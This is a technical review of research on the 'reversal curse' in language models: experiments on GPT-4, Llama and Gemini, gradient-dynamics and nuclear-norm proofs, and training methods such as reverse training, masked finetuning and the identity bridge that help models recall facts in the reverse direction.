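To see whether the curse affects real knowledge, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It identified a parent 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity for only 33 percent of the pairs. GPT-4 had supplied all of these pairs itself, so it had already recalled each fact in the child-to-parent direction. The scoring was generous, since one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

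The Llama-1 base models, which had not been trained to protect private individuals, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. OpenAI's privacy training might have led GPT-4 to withhold answers, but it can't explain the Llama-1 results. The test still has a weakness, because the order in which these facts appeared in GPT-4's training text is unknown.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this celebrity test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Its direct questions ask for the entity that comes second in the Wikipedia passage, and its reverse questions ask for the one that comes first. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played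 its first gig at that club.

Models still did worse on the reverse questions, except when the questions were multiple choice. Letting them reason before answering helped most on reverse questions and obscure facts. So the asymmetry persists in recent models, but this test cannot measure the reversal curse itself, because other training texts may state the same facts in the opposite order, and a model that has read both orders can answer without reversing anything.

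### Whether "B is A" follows from "A is B"

A proper test of reversal starts from a fact $A\,R\,B$ and asks for $A$ given $B$ and the inverse relation $R^{-1}$, so that "mother of" becomes "child of". Swapping the two names without changing the relation can test for a reversal that no model should make. In ordinary language, "Tom Cruise is an actor" does not justify saying "An actor is Tom Cruise", and a model that reversed every sentence would say many false or odd things. A common objection is therefore that these models make no mistake at all. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) concedes that the "A is B" shorthand is misleading.

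The reversed question must also have a clear answer. In *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and Wang (2023) state the assumption that A and B uniquely identify each other. The invented celebrities meet this condition because each description fits only one person. A parent may have several children, so Berglund and colleagues allowed GPT-4 ten attempts.

The failure also appears with relations whose inverse is nearly certain. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 randomly matched married couples. After training only on questions of the form "The husband of Alice is?", the model answered none of the questions asking for the wife correctly.

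A subtler version of the objection is that language models learn to continue human text, and few people would begin a sentence with an obscure mother to introduce her famous son. Berglund and colleagues accept that a model might have inferred the reverse without showing it in its output. But they point out that people often state the same fact in both orders, sometimes in a single document. A model that imitates human text well should therefore make the reverse statement more probable after training on the forward one. Ambiguity or unusual phrasing could explain a modest probability for the correct name, but not a probability as low as a random name's.

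### Which training texts affect the answer

The finetuning experiments used small artificial datasets. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead studied models of up to 52 billion parameters after ordinary pretraining. They used *influence functions*, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much one training text changes the probability of a chosen output.

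Researchers searched the training data for the texts that most increased the probability of "George Washington" after the prompt "The first President of the United States was". In the top texts, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name. The researchers then wrote their own texts about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a text barely changed its influence as long as the name still came last, but moving the name to the front sharply reduced the influence.

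The reversed text still had some influence, which did not change when the researchers deleted the phrase about the presidency. The remaining influence therefore came from the name "Zorald Pfaff" alone, not from what the sentence said about him.

Order also mattered in translation. When the model translated English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that flipping the languages cut influence by at least a factor of ten, although the drop in the example they print is smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030. A text with only the Mandarin scored 0.020, so including the English after it added only 0.010.

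Influence functions estimate small changes around a model's final weights, so they could miss a way of learning across word orders that develops over a long training run, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. The finetuning experiments do not depend on that approximation, and they support the same conclusion.

### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues measured how well GPT-3 models reverse a fact that is in the prompt. They gave each model three worked examples, then stated an invented fact in one order and asked for it in the other. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, scored at least 96.67 percent, and the larger ones scored 100 percent.

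That comparison gave the model one relevant sentence in its prompt, while finetuning trained it on 3,600 documents. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They placed the whole celebrity dataset in the prompt, so the model had to find the right fact among all the others. It still performed almost perfectly on the reversals, while the finetuned version scored near zero. The training texts therefore contain enough information to answer the reversed questions, but the model can do less with that information when it has learned it through finetuning.

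The prompt's advantage was smaller when the comparisons used nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar words interfere with reasoning over a long prompt.

They also found a case where finetuning alone produced some reversal. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, modeled on real ones but with nonsense names, and trained the model on short articles about it. The model then scored above chance on reversed facts, but it may have inferred them from other facts in the articles. If a model reads "birds include eagles" and also "eagles have wings", the wings alone suggest that eagles are birds. A fact with many related facts around it may therefore look reversible even if the model never reverses it.

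### Multiple choice and the order of the training text

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned six chat models on Berglund's invented celebrities and then asked two kinds of question. An open question required the model to produce the answer, while a multiple-choice question listed four options in the prompt. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are typical:

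| Order in training | Given in the question | Open question (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The open scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the response. After name-first training, the models almost never produced the name from the description, but they usually picked the right name from a list. Accuracy on this reverse multiple-choice test ranged from 64.8 to 78.3 percent across the six models, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

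After training on sentences that put the description before the name, the model scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions in both directions. This was true even when the question gave the description and asked for the name, though the same model answered such questions well without options.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting recall from names. They asked finetuned Llama 2 and Vicuna models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, and in 70 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the question, the fact began with a name. One model had learned from description-first sentences that Uriah Hawthorne composed the underwater symphony "Abyssal Melodies". Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. Extending training from 3 passes over the data to 20 did not help. Training on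 multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved only the answers about those people.

### Stored but unreachable, or never stored in reverse

Lin and colleagues conclude that a model trained on name-first facts has learned that the name and the description belong to the same person, but has trouble recalling the name from the description. Calderon and colleagues similarly interpret their results on newer models as failures to retrieve knowledge that the model has. Alternatively, the model may have learned only the forward fact, and the list of options gives it the name it needs to recall that fact. It can then recall a description for each listed name and choose the name whose description matches the question.

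Part of the disagreement is about what "stored" means. An entry in an associative memory that maps a source to a target implies the reverse fact, but a forward pass can't use that entry to retrieve the source from the target. The experiments can only show whether the model has a usable association from the target back to the source.

If the model has even a weak reverse association, the description should make the right name more probable when no names appear in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found no such increase. Lampinen and colleagues also scored the right name against three wrong ones without showing the options, and the finetuned model did far worse than chance. It always gave higher scores to names it had learned to produce as answers, and this bias was strong enough to hide a weak association. The Zorald Pfaff test avoids this problem by measuring the effect on a single name,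 and it also showed no trace of the reverse fact.

If the model instead looks facts up forward from the options, multiple choice should work after name-first training and fail after description-first training, which doesn't teach the model to recall a description from a name. Lin and colleagues found this pattern. It is also evidence against the idea that the models simply chose words that had appeared together in training, since names and descriptions appeared together just as often in the description-first texts. However, forward lookup does not explain every score. After description-first training, the models should have been able to use a description in the prompt to look up the name, but they did not, so a bias towards names must also play a part.

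The results on newer models are consistent with the reverse association being either absent or stored but not recalled. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can complete the original passage, or answer a direct question about it, with the preceding text in the prompt. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But both tasks give the first entity and ask for the second, so a model with no reverse association could pass them. The study would then classify its failure on the reverse question as a failure of recall.

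Reasoning before answering recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models encode but cannot recall directly. The reasoning may help the model retrieve a reverse association that is hard to access, or it may just as easily let the model list candidate names and check each one in the forward direction, as it can when given a list of options. For the invented facts, where researchers know the order of the training text, forward lookup is the better-supported explanation.

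## Why next-token training writes a fact in one direction

The associative memory for Tom Cruise and his mother had a forward entry by construction, but in a real model, gradient descent determines what the weights store. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how gradient descent affects the two directions in models small enough to allow proofs.

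### One gradient step

Their simplest model reads one token and predicts the next. It has a single matrix $\Theta$, and the score of token $y$ after token $x$, before softmax, is

$$\ell(y \mid x) = x^{\top} \Theta\, y$$

where $x$ and $y$ also stand for the tokens' vectors. If the vectors are one-hot, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each score is one entry of $\Theta$. The row belongs to the input token and the column to the predicted token, so "B after A" and "A after B" are two separate entries.

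When the model trains on $x$ followed by $y$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta\Theta = \eta\; x\,\Big(y - \sum_{v} p(v \mid x)\, v\Big)^{\top}$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the token that came next and the model's average prediction. With one-hot vectors, multiplying by $x$ on the left changes only the row of the input token.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and start from $\Theta = 0$, so that every token has a probability of 0.25 after any other. One step on the sequence "A B" with a learning rate of 1 gives

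$$\Delta\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\0\\0\\0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & 0.75 & -0.25 & -0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & 0.75 & -0.25 & -0.25\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for B after A rises by 0.75, and the other three entries in row A fall by 0.25. The new probability of the forward fact is

$$p(B \mid A) = \frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75} + 3e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.48$$

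Row B still contains only zeros, so $p(A \mid B)$ remains 0.25. A second step on the same sequence raises $p(B \mid A)$ to about 0.65, and more steps bring it close to 1, but none of them changes row B.

Other training text can even make the reverse less likely. If B also appears before C, a training step on "B C" lowers the entry for A in row B, and $p(A \mid B)$ drops from 0.25 to about 0.17.

The one-way result depends on the training objective. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, training a model on the same sentence to fill in a hidden A, given B, strengthens the entry from B to A instead.

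### Other pairs in both orders do not help

Real token vectors overlap slightly, so an update that raises the forward score can also raise the reverse score a little. Suppose the vectors for A and B have length one and a dot product of 0.1. Adding $x y^{\top}$ to $\Theta$ then raises the forward score by 1 and the reverse score by $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$.

Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this leakage can help. Their training set contains pairs such as authors and books, represented by random vectors. The model sees all but one of the pairs in both orders, and the last pair only with the author first. The test asks for that author, given the book. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}$ the loss on this reverse query, then with high probability, at every time $t$ during training,

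$$\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(t)}{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(0)} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(t)}{\mathcal{L}(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the training loss can fall to a thousandth of its initial value while the reverse loss falls by no more than 7 percent. The reverse loss starts near the level of random guessing, so it stays there.

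A person who had seen nearly every pair in both orders would probably conclude that the last pair is reversible too. The model could represent that conclusion with a symmetric $\Theta$ (one equal to its transpose), because the score of A after B would then always equal the score of B after A. But next-token training doesn't require symmetry, and gradient descent can fit every training sequence without it. Imposing symmetry on all text would also reverse sentences that should not be reversed, as Zhu and colleagues note about symmetric loss functions.

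The theorem also covers training that starts from pretrained weights, provided that the model's initial predictions for these pairs are close to uniform. However, its condition on the number of dimensions, taken literally, requires about $5 \times 10^{14}$ dimensions for just two pairs and four tokens, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a 90 percent guarantee. The proof therefore doesn't directly guarantee this failure in models of ordinary size, but experiments found it with far fewer dimensions.

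### From the bilinear model to transformers

Zhu and colleagues next analyze a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". When training starts from zero weights, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for every sentence in the training set, but never exceeds $1/M$ for a reverse sentence missing from it, where $M$ is the vocabulary size. This agrees with the finetuning experiments of Berglund and colleagues, in which the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

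The result carries over because this transformer works almost exactly like the bilinear model with one-hot vectors. In the version Zhu and colleagues analyze, the last token cannot attend to itself, so after "A →" attention can read only A. The prediction then depends entirely on A's row in one combined weight matrix, and the arrow has no effect. Because this model cannot use the arrow, the proof doesn't settle whether a model could learn from other pairs that one arrow undoes the other. They also consider two-token relations, where attention can read more than one token. Under further approximations, attention learns to favor the entity, and the reverse probability stays at chance. They extend the argument to chained facts too.

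Their experiments use transformers of the GPT-2 design, trained from scratch, that can read the relation token. The main run used 24 layers and a vocabulary of 800. The training data contained 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. After 3,000 passes over the data, the models predicted the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the missing order of the 60 pairs. The researchers also gave the models one entity at a time and recorded the score for its partner. The scores were large in every direction the models had trained on and close to zero in the missing direction.

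The pattern was the same with 12 and 48 layers, with vocabularies of 20 to 2,000 tokens, and with entities up to three tokens long. So 140 examples of reversal did not teach these models a general rule, even though they had the layers and relation tokens to express one. These results don't show whether many thousands of examples would.

As with larger models, reversal worked when the prompt contained the forward fact. After training on sentences that stated a fact and then its reverse, models of the same design correctly reversed combinations of entities that were not in the training data.

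### Why the smallest solution leaves out the reverse

The proof for the one-layer transformer has another weakness. Real training adjusts an attention head's value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ separately, but Zhu and colleagues treat the product of the two as a single matrix that gradient descent changes directly. This can change what the model learns, though it doesn't limit what the model can compute. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer models of both kinds on a task that requires inferring new facts about some subjects. Both reached zero training loss, but only the model with separate matrices gave the right answers on the test.

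The curse also occurs without the simplification. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues, proves that the version with separate matrices also fails on reversed facts after training on forward facts alone, though for a different reason.

Many different weight matrices can fit the same training data. Once a model ranks every training answer first, it can reduce the loss further just by scaling up its weights, so the weights keep growing, and the question is what proportions they settle into. Gradient descent favors some proportions over others without any instruction to do so, a tendency known as *implicit bias*. Huang and colleagues prove that, with separate matrices, it tends towards solutions of this problem:

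$$\min \lVert W_O W_V^{\top} \rVert_{*} \quad \text{such that each right answer scores at least 1 above every wrong one}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{*}$ stands for the *nuclear norm*. Any matrix is a sum of independent channels, each of which maps one input pattern to one output pattern with a certain strength. The nuclear norm is the sum of those strengths. A matrix in which one channel serves several purposes can therefore have a smaller nuclear norm than a matrix with a separate channel for each. With a single combined matrix, gradient descent instead minimizes the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which sharing channels does not reduce in this way.

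A married couple, Alice and Bob, makes the difference visible. In the matrices below, the columns stand for the input (Alice, then Bob) and the rows for the output in the same order. Each entry is the extra score that the right person gets over other people on the same side, such as Alice over the other wives. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires an entry of at least 1 in the lower left. The reverse fact would go in the upper right, at $g$:

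$$\left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} 0 & g\\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_{*} = 1 + |g|$$

The norm is smallest at $g = 0$, so the solution stores nothing about Bob's wife. When the input is Bob, Alice gets the same score as every other wife. Ma and colleagues prove the same result for any number of couples, if the minimization problem has a single solution.

### What the identity bridge changes

The *identity bridge*, which other researchers first proposed for two-hop questions, adds sentences that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They contain no information about who is married to whom. But they require entries of at least 1 on the diagonal, and this changes which value of $g$ is cheapest:

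$$\left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_{*} = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24, \qquad \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_{*} = 2$$

Filling in the reverse entry now makes the norm smaller, because the matrix of ones needs only one channel, in which Alice and Bob are two labels for the same couple, while the matrix with a gap needs two. The Frobenius norm would rise from about 1.73 to 2, so a model with a single combined matrix would leave the entry unfilled. Ma and colleagues prove that, for any number of couples, the right source scores higher than every other candidate once the identity sentences are in the training set, again if the solution is unique.

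If the matrix treats Alice and Bob alike, something else has to determine which of them is the answer. In the proof, the relation does this. The following scores, for the reverse query about Bob's wife, come from one set of weights that satisfies all the training conditions:

| Part of the query | Alice | Bob | Other wives | Other husbands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from "Bob" | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
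| Score from "wife" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The name favors the couple and the relation favors wives, so Alice has the highest total. If "wife" contributed nothing, Bob would have the highest total, and the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The training set in the proof has no sentences about wives, so the model could not have learned the scores in the "wife" row from them. Instead, Ma and colleagues set the vector for "wife" by hand to the negative of the vector for "husband", so once the model learns that "husband" favors husbands, "wife" automatically favors wives. They defend this as an idealized version of a known regularity in word vectors, where a relation often corresponds to a direction.

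In a one-layer model trained on ten pairs, the identity sentences led to correct answers on all ten reverse queries. Without them, performance stayed at its starting level. The learned matrices also matched the predicted ones, so the theory describes this small model well.

### The link to out-of-context reasoning

Ma and colleagues offer a second way to understand the identity bridge, which turned out to matter for real language models. It uses *out-of-context reasoning*, the task Huang and colleagues studied, in which a model combines what it learned from separate training texts. For example, a model that learns that some people who live in Paris speak French, and that Raul lives in Paris, may conclude that Raul speaks French.

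Huang and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using invented people. The training data gave everyone's city but the language of only one person in five. For the other people, the models ranked the right language at or near the top of ten candidates, with average ranks of 0.00 to 0.13, where 0 is first place. The models also learned arbitrary links, such as between a person's sport and their taste in music, with average ranks of 0.17 to 1.28. So the same mechanism can produce both valid and false conclusions.

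A reversal fits this form if we treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as two separate subjects. The forward fact says that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, and an identity sentence says that the name of Bob is Bob, so the two subjects share a name, just as two people might share a city. The other identity sentence, "The name of Alice is Alice", becomes "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Because Alice's husband has Alice as his wife, the model may infer that Bob, who has the same name, does too. Ma and colleagues prove that the original and rewritten sentences lead to the same minimization problem in their one-layer model, provided that the vector for "name" is the average of the vectors for "husband" and "wife".

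### The test on a language model

Ma and colleagues tried this in their experiment with 100 married couples, where forward facts alone had produced no correct reversals. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta with about a billion parameters. For each couple, the new training data contained three kinds of question and answer:

1. The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
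2. The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
3. The name of Bob is Bob.

In the test, the model had to name Bob's wife. Accuracy rose to about 50 percent. Results were similar on a second task that used parents and children instead of couples.

When the plain identity statement "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the second line, the model never learned to answer the reverse queries, although the two formats are equivalent in the proof. In about 60 percent of cases, it answered that Bob's wife was Bob, which is the error one would expect if "wife" did not act as the exact opposite of "husband" inside the model.

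The successful format also taught the model, within a few training steps, to answer nearly every test question by repeating the name in the question. The share of these answers fell to about 10 percent over the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again while the model was learning the correct reversals. Repeating the forward fact made a large difference to accuracy, and six copies worked best.

Results also depended strongly on the names:

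| Type of name | Example | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 34 | Nearly 100% |
| Two tokens | Sophia | About 50% |
| Three tokens | Catalina | About 10% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the differences to length. But the one-token "names" were all numbers, so the near-perfect score may partly reflect how the model handles numbers. The drop from two tokens to three is harder to explain that way, and it matters more in practice because many real names are long.

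The 50 percent figure may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the best learning rate and weight decay from 18 combinations, and they do not describe using a separate set of questions to make that choice. They also kept the sentences about each couple in the same training batch, which ordinary training would not do.

### Whether the training data contained the reverse

Ma and colleagues say that their method breaks the curse without reversed training data. This is true in the sense that no training sentence puts Bob's name before Alice's. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" also adds no fact about the couple, since it would be true whoever Alice had married.

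As a training signal, however, this line is close to the reverse query. The model has to predict Alice as the wife of a man who is described but not named, and it learns from the first line that this description refers to Bob. If the model's hidden state for "Alice's husband" comes to resemble its state for "Bob", training on the second line is nearly the same as training on "The wife of Bob is Alice".

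The second line also makes the source a prediction target, which ordinary forward training does not. Coda-Forno and colleagues found this necessary for reversal in their own comparison of training objectives. It doesn't seem sufficient, because the plain identity sentence also has Alice as its answer. Unlike that sentence, the successful line uses the inverse relation, "wife", and connects it to Alice through her husband.

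The method shows that a model can learn a reverse fact without reading the two names in reverse order. It doesn't show that forward facts alone are enough, because someone still has to identify the inverse relation and write a suitable sentence for each couple. A stricter test would include that sentence for only half the couples and ask about the other half. If the model answered correctly, it would have learned a general rule about husbands and wives, but Ma and colleagues report no such test.

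### How far the proofs reach

The one-layer results show that a small causal transformer can represent a fact in both directions. Whether it learns both depends on the training data and on which solution gradient descent tends to reach. The results also explain why a model's success on forward facts is weak evidence that it will succeed on the reverse. Next-token training can bring the forward loss close to zero without making the source any more likely than other names when the model is prompted in reverse.

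Large models differ from these networks in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. The proof by Ma and colleagues assumes that attention always weights the entity and the relation equally, whereas real attention heads learn their weights. It also represents each entity as a single one-hot token, so it cannot explain why accuracy falls with longer names. Finally, it leaves out the MLP layers, which are the main store of facts on most accounts. The theorem is about the product of two matrices, so it does not apply to MLP layers, which have a nonlinear function between their two matrices.

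Even within one layer, the nuclear norm theorem describes the direction that the weights approach if training continues indefinitely. It guarantees that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but not that gradient descent finds the smallest solution. The Llama experiment used a different optimizer, a limited number of steps and weights that already contained much other knowledge.

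One result from that experiment does fit the theory. *Weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, also favors a small nuclear norm when a model has separate matrices. Reverse accuracy was 12 percent at a weight decay of 0.15, peaked at 55 percent at 0.30 and fell to 33 percent at 0.45. Weight decay affects training in many other ways, so this only weakly supports the claim that the nuclear norm explains Llama's improvement. The model may instead have learned that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" refer to the same person, which would produce the same answers.

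The assumption about relation vectors has the least support. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about husbands and wives, so if ordinary training made the two relations exact opposites, the plain identity sentences should have worked at least some of the time.

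## What changes inside a model that learns both directions

Several training methods teach models to answer reverse queries. Some rewrite the training text, while others change what the model can attend to or which tokens it has to predict. All of them make the model predict the source with the target in its context, which ordinary training on a forward fact never does. It is less clear whether the model then stores one version of the fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or stores the reverse as a second fact.

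### Which tokens the model predicts from which

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the reversal curse with the chain rule of probability. The probability of seeing two tokens together splits up in two ways:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

Next-token training fits only the factors in the left-to-right product $p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)$, and it doesn't force the model's values for $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ to agree with them. The probability of a text of $D$ tokens can be factorized in $D!$ orders, and standard training uses only the left-to-right one.

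On this account, reversing the training text token by token should not help much. The reversed text contains "Cruise Tom", so the model learns to predict "Cruise" from the mother's name and then "Tom" from "Cruise". To answer an ordinary question, it has to produce "Tom" first, which it was not trained to do from the mother's name alone.

Training a model to restore hidden tokens can also fail. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, learned by restoring a random 15 percent of the tokens. At that rate, all three tokens of a three-token name are hidden together only about 0.3 percent of the time. When only part of the name is hidden, the model can usually guess it from the rest. If the share of hidden tokens varies randomly from none to all, the whole name is hidden 25 percent of the time, but often much of the sentence is hidden too.

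Kitouni and colleagues compared these objectives on artificial key-value pairs. The models trained on all the pairs and on some of the queries, and the test used the remaining queries:

| Training objective | Value from key (%) | Key from value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100 | 0 |
| Next token, with token-reversed copies | 100 | 0 |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21 | 22 |
| Masking at a random rate | 100 | 100 |

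The advantage was smaller on realistic text. A small model trained on Wikipedia passages with random-rate masking answered 7.9 percent of the reverse questions correctly, compared with 4.3 percent for a next-token model of the same size. It answered fewer forward questions correctly, 11 percent compared with 14 percent. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is harder than predicting the next token, and on fictional biographies reverse accuracy kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100 percent.

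### Reversed text with names kept whole

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, keep next-token prediction and change only the text. The model trains on every document twice, once as written and once in reverse order. In the most careful version, a program finds the names and keeps the words within each name in their normal order, so "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise". The researchers compare the reversed text to a second language that the model can easily distinguish from the first, and they hope that facts learned in one will be available in the other.

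The first test used invented pairs of names. The training data contained every pair in the forward order and half of them also in the reverse order. Standard training scored zero on reverse queries about the other half. Reversing the training text word by word gave 95.8 percent accuracy for two-word names, but only 16.9 percent for three-word names and 2.0 percent for five-word names. When the reversal kept the words within each name in their original order, accuracy was 100 percent at every length. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing the order of the segments also worked, provided the maximum segment length was at least the length of the names.

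In a test on 100,000 fictional biographies, each model could begin its answer only with the part of the name it had learned to predict first in its reversed training text. Given a person's details, models trained on word-reversed text produced the right last name 99.3 percent of the time and the right full name 0.0 percent of the time. Models trained on reversed text that kept names whole produced the right full name 99.0 percent of the time, but the right last name only 0.3 percent of the time when asked for it alone.

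None of these models could name a person from a birth date alone. The reversed biographies put the name after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from them together. Kitouni and colleagues reached 68 percent on this question in a smaller dataset using random-rate masking, which hides different details each time.

Golovneva and colleagues also finetuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on invented celebrities. After name-first training, accuracy at producing the name from the description rose from 0 percent to 89.7 percent when names stayed whole, and to 99.0 percent with random segments. After description-first training, accuracy at producing the description from the name was only 6.0 percent when names stayed whole, because the program that keeps names whole does not do the same for descriptions. With random segments, it was 70.0 percent.

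The gains were smaller in pretraining. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens in both orders, could name a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent in 10.4 percent of cases, with ten attempts allowed. A model trained with the same amount of compute on two trillion tokens of ordinary text did so in 3.9 percent. The reverse-trained model did slightly worse on standard benchmarks, averaging 47.6 percent compared with 49.4 percent.

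Reversed text could also teach a model to swap entities in relations that do not allow it, such as "Alice likes Bob". Kitouni and colleagues tested for this with chains of three entities, in which the middle one has a different neighbor on each side. When the reversed text was unmarked, the model gave the wrong neighbor 44 percent of the time. Adding simple markers around it removed these errors.

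### Seeing both sides of a gap

Other methods keep the word order and let the model use the text after a gap. Lv and colleagues compared two ways of finetuning GLM, a family of models built to fill in missing spans of text, on name-first facts about invented celebrities. With next-token prediction, the 2-billion-parameter and 10-billion-parameter models both scored zero on the reverse test. With gap filling, they scored 88 and 74 percent. Since the models and facts were the same, the difference must come from the finetuning objective.

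Llama's causal mask prevents gap filling of this kind, so Lv and colleagues removed the mask during finetuning and restored it afterwards. Because Llama encodes how far back each token lies and had never processed a token that lies ahead, they treated each token ahead like one the same distance back. Reverse accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points.

*Masked diffusion models* fill gaps both in training and when generating text. During training, the model sees a text with a random share of its tokens hidden and has to restore them. To write an answer, it starts with all the answer's tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds. The two examples in this literature are LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion.

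*Masked finetuning* gets a similar effect from an ordinary decoder-only model. Each training example contains a fact with some words blanked out, then a separator, then the full fact, and only the full version counts toward the loss. If the blanked version hides "Daphne Barrington" but shows that she directed "A Journey Through Time", the model has already read the title when it has to predict "Daphne" in the full version. The model therefore learns to predict the source from the target, even though the causal mask stays in place.

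### One fact or two entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues asked what the models that pass the reversal test have learned. They compared masked language modeling, the BERT objective, with masked finetuning. The simplest dataset had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The models trained on it from scratch and saw nearly all of its 20,000 facts in both orders, with 200 facts in the forward order only. For the language datasets, the researchers finetuned BERT-Large with masked language modeling and Gemma-3 4B with masked finetuning. The table gives accuracy on reverse queries about facts that appeared only in the forward order:

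| Dataset | Masked language modeling (%) | Masked finetuning (%) | Source never predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense entities | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

With ordinary next-token training, the model again scored near zero, so in simple reversal even 19,800 examples of reversible facts did not teach it to reverse the remaining 200. The gaps between the two masking methods are harder to interpret because BERT-Large and Gemma differ in size, design and pretraining.

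The last column comes from an experiment that never hid the source. The models could still attend to both entities and still had to predict the relation and the target, but they completely lost the ability to reverse. In a related test, a model trained with masked language modeling had the target in its input in every example but never had to predict it. When prompted for the target in the trained word order, it scored zero. So attending to an entity does not teach a model to produce it, even when the model can attend to the whole sentence.

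This explains why the methods work but not how the model stores the result. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore compared activations inside the MLP layers just before the model answers. For each fact, they measured the angle between the state for the forward question and the state for the reverse question. If the model used the same representation of the fact for both questions, these states should be closer together than those of unrelated facts. The states remained far apart under both objectives.

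Two states can be far apart and still have a regular relationship. A model might turn any fact's forward state into its reverse state by adding the same vector, much as a relation can correspond to a direction in word vectors. To look for such a vector, the researchers subtracted each fact's reverse state from its forward state. They made a second set of differences by subtracting the state for another fact instead, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.

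After masked finetuning, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. After masked language modeling, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. The paper is inconsistent about a secondary finding, which method groups facts more strongly by subject. It names masked finetuning when discussing distances, but masked language modeling when discussing the classifier and in the conclusion.

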